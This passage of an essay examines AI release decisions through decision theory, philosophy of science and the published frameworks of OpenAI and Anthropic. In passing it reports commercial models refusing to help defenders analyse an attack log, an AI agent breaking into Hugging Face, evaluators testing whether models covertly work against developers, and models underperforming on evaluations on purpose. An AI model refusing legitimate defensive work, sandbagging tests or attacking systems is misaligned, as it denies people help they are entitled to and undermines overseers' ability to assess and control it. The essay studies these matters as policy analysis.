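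Norton may well be right about physics, but his objection doesn't undermine the argument about releases. Someone who recommends that a company release a model is advising people who will act on the advice, which fits Norton's broad meaning exactly. At most, his objection would exempt the technical staff who run the tests from that argument.

### Errors inside the tests

Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that even technical staff must weigh the consequences of errors, because researchers risk harmful errors long before anyone accepts a hypothesis. Her examples are studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory rats.

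Researchers who choose a strict statistical standard get few false positives, in which a harmless dose looks harmful, but more false negatives, in which a harmful dose looks harmless. A lax standard does the reverse. Too many false positives burden industry with needless regulation, and too many false negatives leave the public exposed to harmful doses. Only a bigger or better study reduces both errors, and a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

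Researchers then classify what they see. Pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from one study three times, in 1978 for the original paper, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven experts in 1990 disagreed on some slides and settled them by majority vote. Douglas argues that a pathologist who classifies every borderline slide as "not cancer" has accepted a higher risk of missed cancers over a higher risk of false alarms. Hiding the dose from the pathologists could not fully solve this problem, because livers at the higher doses showed visible damage. Douglas does not prove that anyone's values affected the counts, and the categories had changed by 1990.

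Finally, researchers interpret the results. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of cancer. Some toxicologists concluded that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, while others replied that a study with 50 rats in each group cannot detect one extra cancer per hundred rats. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about a hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

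People who test AI models choose the score that triggers a warning, grade half-useful answers to questions about pathogens, and decide what a test with no failures shows. If a filter stops all 50 attacks in a test, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) considers the consequences of errors in a contest where machine-learning models tried to predict how people's lives would turn out. Wrongly concluding that life outcomes are unpredictable could make public policy less effective, while wrongly concluding that they are predictable could lead people to trust algorithms too much.

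Douglas limits the role that the cost of an error can play. It can change how much evidence a person demands, but it is never evidence itself, and wanting something to be true remains a bad reason to believe it. A manager may ask for a harder test because a mistake would be terrible, but may not count the severity of that mistake as a test result.

### The release rule

Rudner's idea can be stated exactly for a simple case in which a model is either safe or dangerous, and the developer can either release it or hold it back. Let B be the value lost by holding back a safe model, and H the loss from releasing a dangerous one. Releasing a safe model or holding back a dangerous one causes no loss.

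| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | H |
| Hold | B | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. The expected loss, meaning each loss multiplied by its probability, is p × H for releasing and (1 − p) × B for holding. Releasing is better when

p × H < (1 − p) × B

Adding p × B to both sides gives p × (B + H) < B, and so

p < B / (B + H)

The right-hand side is the highest probability of danger at which release is still the better choice. This limit is 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad. Jeffrey gives the example of a skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and who would dislike a soaking as much as he would enjoy skating. He should skate, because he puts the chance of the ice breaking at 20 per cent, which is below the limit. If H is 99 times B, the limit falls to 1 per cent.

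The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer used the same formula to find the threshold at which a disease is probable enough that treatment does more good than harm. In a release decision, holding the model back corresponds to treatment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) calls the formula one of the most important advances in medical decision-making, but reports that clinicians have not used it widely because its thresholds often looked implausibly far from what doctors do. The paper's revision lets patients weight the harms of treatment for themselves. If a patient minds the side effects twice as much as the disease's own harm, the threshold doubles, even though the medical facts are the same.

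They also warn against counting the same uncertainty twice, which is easy to do with AI models. If "dangerous" means that a model could help someone make a weapon, H has to allow for the chance that nobody tries. But if "dangerous" means that the model would lead to an attack, p already includes that chance, and discounting H for it again makes the release look safer than it is.

### Three examples

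In this invented example, Nadia and Tom sit on the same committee, and both put the probability that a model is dangerous at 0.5 per cent. Nadia thinks a dangerous release would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay, so the highest probability of danger she will accept is 1/100, or 1 per cent, and she votes to release. Tom thinks it would be 999 times as bad, so his limit is 1/1,000, or 0.1 per cent, and he votes to hold.

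They agree on every fact about the model, and their disagreement doesn't come from an arithmetic error. A new test result that a safe model is a little more than five times as likely to produce as a dangerous one would end the disagreement by bringing the probability of danger below Tom's limit too. But the committee couldn't learn from the test who was right about H.

In the second example, two reviewers share Nadia's limit of 1 per cent but have different priors, the probabilities they gave to the model being dangerous before seeing the test. Ines starts at 10 per cent, perhaps because the previous model surprised her, and Paul starts at 1 per cent. The model then passes a test that 90 per cent of safe models and 18 per cent of dangerous ones would pass, so a pass is five times as likely if the model is safe.

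After the pass, each reviewer divides the odds of danger by five. Ines's odds fall from 1:9 to 1:45, a probability of about 2.2 per cent, and Paul's fall from 1:99 to 1:495, or about 0.2 per cent. Both updates are correct, but Ines still holds and Paul releases. Another independent pass on an equally good test would bring Ines to about 0.4 per cent and end the dispute. Ines and Paul therefore have a reason to keep testing, which people with very different values of H may not have.

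In the third example, a dangerous release would cause the world a loss of 999, as Tom believes, but the company would bear only a tenth of that through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its name. If the company counts only its own losses, its H is 99.9 and its limit is 1/100.9, or about 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. It therefore releases at a probability of 0.5 per cent, because its own expected loss is about 0.5 from releasing and nearly 1 from holding. The expected loss to everyone together from releasing is about 5.

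This result depends on the company keeping the whole benefit. If it also captured only a tenth of B, the limit would return to 0.1 per cent, since only the ratio of the two losses matters. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes such a company in its model of releases, as a laboratory that maximises its profit minus its share of the harm. A laboratory that earns money from controlled access may hold back more than is good for society, because it doesn't count what defenders lose. One that wants to set a technical standard or undercut a rival's product may release too much, because other people bear the harm from misuse.

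None of this requires bad faith. The arithmetic shows only what a company would do if it followed those incentives. It takes testimony and records to find out whether incentives actually change the judgement of people inside AI companies.

### What the rule leaves out

Developers can usually wait and run another test. Pauker and Kassirer added that option for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), replacing a single threshold with two. Between the two thresholds, the doctor should test before deciding.

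The same happens to Nadia's limit. Suppose the committee can run the test that Ines and Paul used, with a loss of 0.1 from the delay. If the probability is 0.5 per cent, releasing at once has an expected loss of about 0.5. Testing first, and releasing only after a pass, lowers this to about 0.29, including the delay and the chance that a safe model fails. She should therefore test, although she would release under the simple rule. With these numbers, she should release at once only if the probability is below about 0.25 per cent, and hold without testing only if it is above about 4.3 per cent.

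This test is useless to Tom because he would hold the release whatever the result. Even a pass would leave his estimate at 0.1004 per cent, just above his limit. When one committee member calls for more testing and another calls it a waste of time, both may be right by their own standards.

Waiting can make a model safer as well as better understood. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) begins by applying a rule of the same form to a much larger decision, whether to launch an AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Bostrom supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if the launch went well. Holding back a safe system would then lose 1,360 years per person, and launching a deadly one would lose 40, so the rule favours launching unless the chance that the system is deadly exceeds about 97 per cent. The limit is this high because of the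 lifespans he assumed and because he deliberately counted only people who already exist. Including the loss of all future generations in the harm from a deadly launch would make the limit much lower.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the danger. A long delay is unnecessary if the research progresses quickly and nearly pointless if it progresses very slowly. The best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for.

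Some harms cannot be undone, but the simple rule accounts for this only if someone includes it in H. Commey adds a separate one-off cost for open releases because nobody can recall published weights. Holding a model also keeps the choice open, unlike releasing it, because a developer that waits can still release next month.

The rule also judges one decision at a time, so a committee can apply a sensible limit to every release and still accumulate a total risk that none of its members would have approved. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap each leading company's existential risk at, for example, 1 per cent a month. By Gan's formula, a company that stayed at that cap for a year would run a risk of about 11 per cent.

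The biggest gap is p, the probability of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that estimating the risks of AI is extremely hard, and that a fixed limit may reward artificially low estimates. It recommends that such limits inform release decisions without determining them. That seems right, because an honest estimate of "somewhere between 0.03 and 3 per cent" does not show whether the risk is below a limit of 1 per cent. Outsiders also cannot easily tell which limit a company is using, and Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to make developers' criteria for acceptable risk consistent enough to compare.

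### Treating a model as dangerous unless tests rule it out

Statisticians in Jeffrey's day already had a method for problems in which nobody can justify a probability. Under Abraham Wald's minimax rule, a person compares the worst possible result of each option and picks the option whose worst result is least bad. In Nadia's case the worst result of releasing is a loss of 99 and the worst result of holding is a loss of 1, so she would hold however unlikely the danger, even after a hundred clean tests. Jeffrey called this a counsel of extreme pessimism, though he accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise and regretted that nobody could say when.

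A precautionary rule such as "treat the model as dangerous unless we can rule it out" is milder, because evidence can still clear the model. It mainly matters when test results are inconclusive. Under the B/(B + H) rule, an uninformative test leaves each reviewer at their prior, and Paul's prior allows him to release the model. Under the precautionary rule, the model stays restricted after the same test, and the people who want to release it need a better test.

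If Ines and Paul cannot agree on a prior, the committee has to work with a range of estimates after the test, from 0.2 to 2.2 per cent. Under the rule, only the top of that range matters, so the committee holds the release. In effect the most worried member decides, and the members argue instead about which worries are credible enough to include.

But "ruled out" cannot mean a probability of zero, because no test can show that. Somebody has to set a limit, which again depends on B and H. Nadia would say that a probability of 0.5 per cent rules the danger out, and Tom would say it does not. Developers who write that they "cannot rule out" a capability therefore leave readers to guess the limit.

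Gan shows that a precautionary regulator may be unable to guarantee both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline for development. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so a guarantee has to hold at every level of productivity the regulator cannot rule out. In Gan's scenario, built on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the final model's danger is about 57 times the ceiling, and removing it takes at least 17.2 months of pure safety research at the expected productivity. The deadline is 30 months, so no policy can guarantee both if the regulator cannot rule out productivity below 57 per cent of the expected level.

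A committee that applies precaution only to release will miss the danger of holding a model back. Commey shows that restriction delays only people who have no other route to a similar ability. If well-funded attackers can steal or copy a substitute sooner than small defenders can obtain one, withholding may hurt the defenders more. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) examines an intermediate option, giving defenders the new model first. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, early access for defenders was the best choice in 95 per cent of 150 simulated cases with varying assumptions. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and Commey's parameters are also illustrative.

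Commey also describes a case in which caution delayed a defender. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's staff first tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because their safeguards treated the attack commands as a request for help with hacking. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on their own machines.

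## How a company's decision differs from a scientific community's

Nadia and Tom, the committee members with different limits, could go on arguing indefinitely, as scientists often do. Kuhn accepted this. He trusted the collective judgement of people trained in the field, and asked what better criterion there could be than the group's decision. But *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* concedes that Kuhn's account of how individuals choose cannot explain how a group comes to agree. A company settles such disagreements by giving someone the authority to decide.

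### Who decides, when, and on what evidence

Kitcher (1990) recalls in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that almost every chemist in Europe favoured the phlogiston theory in 1774, and that by 1804 the field had abandoned it. No official ended the dispute. Similarly, the biologists Vale and Hyman write that, apart from prize committees, science has no appointed judges of who discovered something first, and that the answer emerges from citations over years or even decades.

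A release has a date, and a few people decide whether to go ahead. One of them is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* quotes him as "deeply uncomfortable" that a few people at a few companies make such decisions.

A chemist who doubted the oxygen theory could weigh the substances himself, but someone who doubts a developer's tests of an unreleased model needs the developer's permission to run others, and perhaps to publish the results. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six in the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential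 information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused and how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

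Mistakes are also easier to undo in science. A chemist who backed the wrong theory could switch to another the following year, having mostly wasted his own time, whereas a developer that recalls a model cannot undo the harm people have already done with it.

Scientists can keep working on a theory that most of their field rejects. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving continents would take impossibly large forces, but the geologist Alexander du Toit went on developing the theory of continental drift, and geologists later accepted that continents move. A safety researcher who loses an argument about a release cannot pursue the alternative in this way, because the company releases the model anyway. The researcher can ask for more tests, object in writing, speak publicly or leave. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*,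 which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton, who left Anthropic that year, publicly warned about safety, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. A resignation may get attention, but the company then makes its next decision with one fewer sceptic.

Companies and scientists are also rewarded at different times. A scientist's reputation depends on whether colleagues accept a result after trying to disprove it. A company earns money from the day of release, while evidence of harm comes later, if at all. A company can also profit from caution. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, some readers took it for a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale.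 Outsiders may therefore discount a developer's arguments, whether for release or for caution.

### Why science benefits from disagreement

Kitcher worked out the mathematics behind Kuhn's remark that disagreement spreads risk. In one of his examples, chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule can either study it with X-rays or build toy models and guess. They all agree that X-rays are more promising, so they all use them, and they still haven't found the structure.

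Suppose that a method's chance of success with n people working on it is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the most the method can offer, however many people join, and k is how quickly extra people help. Assume also that only one method can work. With N people in all, the best number to put on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

In an invented example, there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and the two methods have maximum chances of success of 50 and 30 per cent. If all 20 use the better method, their chance of success is 49 per cent. The formula gives 11.3 as the best number to put on that method, and splitting the chemists 11 and 9 raises the chance to nearly 70 per cent.

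Selfish chemists would come close to this split without anyone directing them. Suppose that whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist using the crowded X-ray method has a reason to switch to the other, where fewer people would share the prize. With these numbers, the switching stops at 14 and 6, which gives a 68 per cent chance of success. Kitcher concluded that the desire for fame and fortune can help a community find the truth.

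Michael Strevens made a related argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were, and he explains this custom as a way of spreading researchers across projects to society's benefit. But the mathematical models behind these arguments are sensitive to their assumptions. On a project page also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg writes that he and Ryan Muldoon got qualitatively different behaviour when they slightly weakened two key assumptions. The models show that ambition can divide researchers well, but not that it generally does.

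Kitcher also identified when a community should not divide. For two rival theories he compares

p × u₂ with (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and p is the best chance that the true one overcomes its present problems. The value u₁ is what the community gains if everyone backs the true theory from the start, and u₂ is the smaller gain from settling the question after a period of divided work. Division is better when the left side is larger. If p is 0.5 and u₂ is half of u₁, the left side is 0.25 u₁. Chemists facing odds of 51 to 49 should divide, because the right side is only 0.02 u₁. At 80 to 20 it is 0.6 u₁, and they should all back the favourite.

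Placing a high value on immediate action therefore favours uniformity, and companies often do so. But Kitcher's advice to divide effort still applies in the weeks before a release, until the company decides. A developer can assign some staff to build the best case that the model is dangerous, whatever they personally believe, and others to build the best case that it is safe.

### Longino's four conditions

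Disagreement is useful only if people respond to one another. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, the philosopher Helen Longino argues that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, so the same data can support different hypotheses. Anthropic's manipulation test, for example, is alarming only to people who assume that simulated targets react like real voters. Someone who shares an assumption is unlikely to notice it, so Longino looks to criticism between people with different points of view. She sets four conditions under which a community's agreement counts as knowledge.

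A scientific community needs publicly recognised places to criticise evidence, methods and reasoning, such as the journals and conferences that Lee and Schunn give as examples. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group provides a place for such criticism, but it isn't public. Anyone can criticise the system card, but it usually appears with the model, so criticism can affect only the next release.

**Response to criticism.** Longino asks a community not only to tolerate dissent but to change its beliefs in response. Developers sometimes do this. In 2023, Amodei thought proposals for a slowdown made little sense. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues for one, citing AI's growing part in building its successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The incidents probably did more than the critics to persuade him, since the critics had been saying much the same for three years.

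**Shared standards.** Criticism has to appeal to standards that the community publicly accepts and that outsiders can apply too. Published safety frameworks meet this requirement fairly well, because anyone can compare a company's conduct with its rules, but the company also writes those rules. Nathan Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei replied at length, listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos. Longino accepts changes to standards if they result from criticism. A company under competitive pressure has other reasons to change its rules, and outsiders can rarely tell which reason prevailed.

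**Equality of intellectual authority.** Longino writes that consensus must not result from political or economic power or from excluding dissenting perspectives. Developers do worst on this condition, since the person who decides also controls everyone's job. Lee and Schunn call the condition "tempered" equality because it doesn't give everyone an equal say on everything, and ability and education count. A developer should therefore give a biologist's opinion on pathogens more weight than a sales manager's, but it breaks the condition when the chief executive's opinion on pathogens outweighs the biologist's.

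The people who would bear the harm are not part of the decision either. This may affect which criteria the company uses at all, because a committee whose members share the same list is unlikely to notice what is missing from it. Longino, for example, found that feminist writers on science valued theories for being applicable to human needs and for spreading power more widely, and neither criterion is on Kuhn's list.

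Her conditions are for communities that want knowledge, but a company also needs a decision. A developer could separate the two by having its specialists argue as equals about what the tests show and write down where they disagree before one person decides what to do.

### When any one developer can release

A company's decision also differs from a scientist's because rivals make similar decisions at the same time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Even if they all want only the common good, someone will take the step too often, because the most optimistic person decides for the rest.

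Suppose that five developers could each release a model with the same dangerous ability, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59 per cent. There is therefore a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them releases. In general, with N developers and an error rate of p, the chance is

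1 − (1 − p)^N

and with ten developers it reaches 65 per cent.

The unilateralist's curse takes its name from auctions, where the winner often pays too much. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else in the auction thought the item was worth less. Larger groups usually get closer to the truth, because the average of many independent estimates tends to be accurate. But the highest estimate leads to a release, and it rises further above the truth as the group grows.

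The same arithmetic works in reverse when any one person can block a step. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. The table uses five hypothetical judges, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about a model in either direction.

| Approvals needed for release | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of holding a safe one |
|---|---|---|
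| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

Rival developers match the top row. A company in which the chief executive, a board committee and a trust can each block a release is closer to the bottom row. Its vetoes may hold back a safe model while a rival with fewer vetoes releases a dangerous one.

The 41 per cent figure holds only if developers make mistakes independently, which they probably don't. Developers use similar tests and hire one another's staff, and Amodei left OpenAI with six colleagues to start Anthropic. If all five developers always made the same mistake, the chance of a dangerous release would stay at 10 per cent, but a vote would no longer help because every row of the table would show 10 per cent. Developers also influence those that decide later, because once one has released, the others can truthfully argue that their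 own release adds little risk.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. The actors can share their evidence, or each can require a higher estimated benefit before acting alone. In the paper's model, where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two actors should act only above 0.54, and each of four only above 1. The actors can also defer to the group even when they disagree with it. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in February 1975.

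AI companies have proposed similar arrangements. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, suggested that competitors review each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body to test models. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though he warns that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that China's leadership called it a "Cold War playbook".

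Even a successful vote among developers would leave out many of the people most worried about the technology, because some who could have built it thought it too dangerous to try. Bostrom and colleagues make this point in general terms. The vote would also leave out the millions who would live with the result.

Critics reply that lone actors have often been right. *The Unilateralist's Curse* raises the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the secret Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. That is little reassurance about AI, where other pressures add to the curse. The employees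 who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

### Where the difference is one of degree

Working scientists are less free than Kuhn's astronomers. On a grant panel, a few people choose by a deadline, and a rejected applicant may have no way to continue. Kitcher saw a use for "local autocracy", in which a laboratory director moves a whole team to a neglected theory that one defector could not advance alone. Scientists also keep secrets. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody.

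Scientists race to publish first much as companies race to release. Stein (2021) used records of protein structures to compare teams that won such races with teams that lost. The losers were 2.5 per cent less likely to publish and 18 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and they received 20 per cent fewer citations. This penalty is real but far from total, yet the fear of losing can still lower standards. Arizona State University's *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021) describes a model by Leo Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan of science under the priority rule. In the model, competition pushes scientists towards smaller samples, because a rival may publish while they collect larger ones, and the results become less reliable. A developer that shortens its tests because a competitor is about to launch also gives up reliability for speed.

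Developers have become a little more open to outside scrutiny. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access. Amodei compares such arrangements to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, whereas large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of examined practice. Reading the internal documents alone could take most of the team's time.

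Drug regulators' advisory committees fall between a company's decision process and a scientific community's. The US Food and Drug Administration can ask outside specialists to examine a company's evidence for a medicine, usually in a public meeting that ends with a vote. The specialists argue from shared criteria, as Kuhn's scientists do, and the public can see where they disagree. But they meet for a day or two about one product and work mainly from evidence the company and the agency have prepared, and the agency can decide against them.

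## What published safety frameworks fix and what they leave to judgement

AI developers mostly write the standards they use to judge their own models, whereas specialists on a drug committee judge a medicine by standards its maker did not write. A developer's safety framework is the closest thing to a written list of the criteria its staff share, so it shows how much the company can settle in advance and which decisions still require judgement.

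OpenAI sets a minimum that a dangerous model must meet before release, but words it in a way that two reviewers could interpret differently. Anthropic used to set minimums too, but since February 2026 it has instead promised to explain publicly why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI's approach resembles the hypothetical committee's rule of excluding any option with a safety score below 5. Anthropic's is closer to the same committee's other method, which added up weighted scores for safety and usefulness.

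### OpenAI's thresholds

The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it meets five criteria. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. That harm must be severe, impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or irreparable. OpenAI based this list partly on Meta's framework.

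Three areas meet the criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet the criteria. A model that was extraordinarily good at changing people's votes would therefore cross no threshold, and OpenAI would rely on its usage rules and misuse monitoring.

Each area has two thresholds, High for models that make an existing danger significantly worse and Critical for models that create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Models at either level need adequate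 safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development because they could do harm before any customer uses them.

Some of these definitions contain numbers. For example, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Most of the others depend on adjectives that staff have to interpret. They can count how often a model breaks into a test network, but they have to judge whether that network is as hard to attack as the "reasonably hardened" ones in the definition. Biologists can measure how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory and still disagree about whether the help is "meaningful".

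A test score above the warning level isn't decisive either, because the Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence, including how reliable the test was. OpenAI explains in its Frontier Governance Framework that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but cannot show that a model has it. The company says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is the precautionary rule that kept Paul's model restricted after an uninformative test, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied it to Astra. But OpenAI describes this as something it has done out of caution, and does not promise to do it every time.

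A model's capabilities are harder to judge if it underperforms on purpose. If OpenAI suspects this, it plans either to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or to use a cautious estimate of the highest score the model could have reached. Choosing that estimate takes judgement, because the model's actual scores are a poor guide to it.

### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

Once a model reaches High, its release depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff first list the ways the harm could happen. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well the safeguards work, and a pass mark.

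OpenAI accepts three kinds of claim about malicious users: that they will not get the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitors will catch them before the harm grows too large, or that the company admits only people it can trust. Much of the evidence for these claims is measurable. For example, testers can record how much effort it takes to get past the model's refusals, how quickly the company blocks a trick after learning of it, and whether a banned user can open new accounts undetected.

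The advisory group then decides whether all this is enough, considering how capable the model is, how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already create. OpenAI gives no figure for how much remaining risk is acceptable, so Nadia and Tom, whose limits differ by a factor of ten, could both accept the whole framework and still vote differently.

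OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new text clearly better than the old one, but objected that the parts on safeguards don't specify how sure the company has to be, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That objection seems right about the wording. OpenAI could have listed kinds of evidence that would never be enough, such as a filter that only its own staff had attacked. This would not require a numerical limit, which a defender could call false precision because nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe well enough to compare it with one. The framework instead gives examples of good safeguards and warns that they are not a checklist, so a reviewer cannot object by pointing to a missing item.

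The 2025 framework is even less specific about Critical models, with no examples of the safeguards they need. It requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified some, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026, after evidence about Astra had arrived, OpenAI described new monitoring and security rules and announced that it would revise the framework, most of which dates back to 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On 1 September it designated Astra as its first Critical model. OpenAI therefore worked out much of what a Critical model needs during the same weeks it was judging Astra.

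This may have been hard to avoid, because nobody knew in 2025 which protections such a model would need. But it weakens the halt rule, which otherwise looks like the firmest commitment in the document, because the company that has to stop also writes the standard that allows it to start again.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI tells the Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. The company's leadership appoints the group's members to renewable one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. If the members are split, the recommendation that reaches the chief executive may therefore reflect only the chair's view.

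The chief executive can reject the group's recommendation or decide without the group, so the group cannot delay a release by failing to reach a conclusion. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require the board's approval for a release, so the chief executive's approval is enough unless the board intervenes.

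The advisory group's job is to judge the remaining risk, and its list of considerations does not include benefits. The chief executive, who accepts that risk on the company's behalf, is free to weigh it against anything else. This is close to the division of labour Jeffrey wanted, except that the advisory group gives a verdict rather than the probability Jeffrey's vaccine scientist would have given.

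### When a rival releases without safeguards

OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously, then judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that comparison.

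The reasoning behind this is marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what would happen anyway. Tom put the loss from a dangerous release at 999 times the loss from a needless delay, so his limit on the probability of danger was 0.1 per cent. If a rival's unprotected model would cause nine tenths of that loss whatever Tom's company did, his own release would add only 99.9 times the loss from a needless delay. His limit would then rise to about 1 per cent, and he would release the model he had voted to hold.

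But the rival's model also supplies some of the benefits. If it supplies nine tenths of them too, the loss from delay falls to 0.1 and Tom's limit returns to 0.1 per cent. A marginal-risk argument that discounts the harm but not the benefit will nearly always favour release.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than this arithmetic, because they forbid any meaningful increase in overall risk, however large the benefit. But OpenAI could meet the last condition by being only slightly more careful than the least careful developer. A series of small reductions in safeguards could also add up to a large one, even if none meaningfully increased risk on its own. OpenAI makes all these judgements itself, though outsiders would at least know that it had made them.

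Rivals have less influence on the thresholds. OpenAI measures a model's help to a novice against the tools that existed in 2021, so a model does not stop being rated High just because competitors have released similar ones. Anthropic similarly uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on new biological and chemical weapons. If the baseline moved every year, successive models could become very dangerous without any one adding much to the last.

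### Anthropic's move from fixed levels to arguments

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was more like a set of rules. According to GovAI, it defined capability levels and the protections each one required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time.

Exact rules proved awkward within a year. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The second version of its safety policy lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to put frequency ahead of quality. It also replaced tests named in advance with a requirement to argue that a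 model was far enough from a threshold. These reasons are sensible, but outsiders can check whether a deadline was met much more easily than whether an argument is sound.

By February 2026, Anthropic was writing that it could no longer easily rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

Later that month, Anthropic released version 3.0, a complete rewrite. The current version, 3.4 of July 2026, has two lists for each capability threshold: what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

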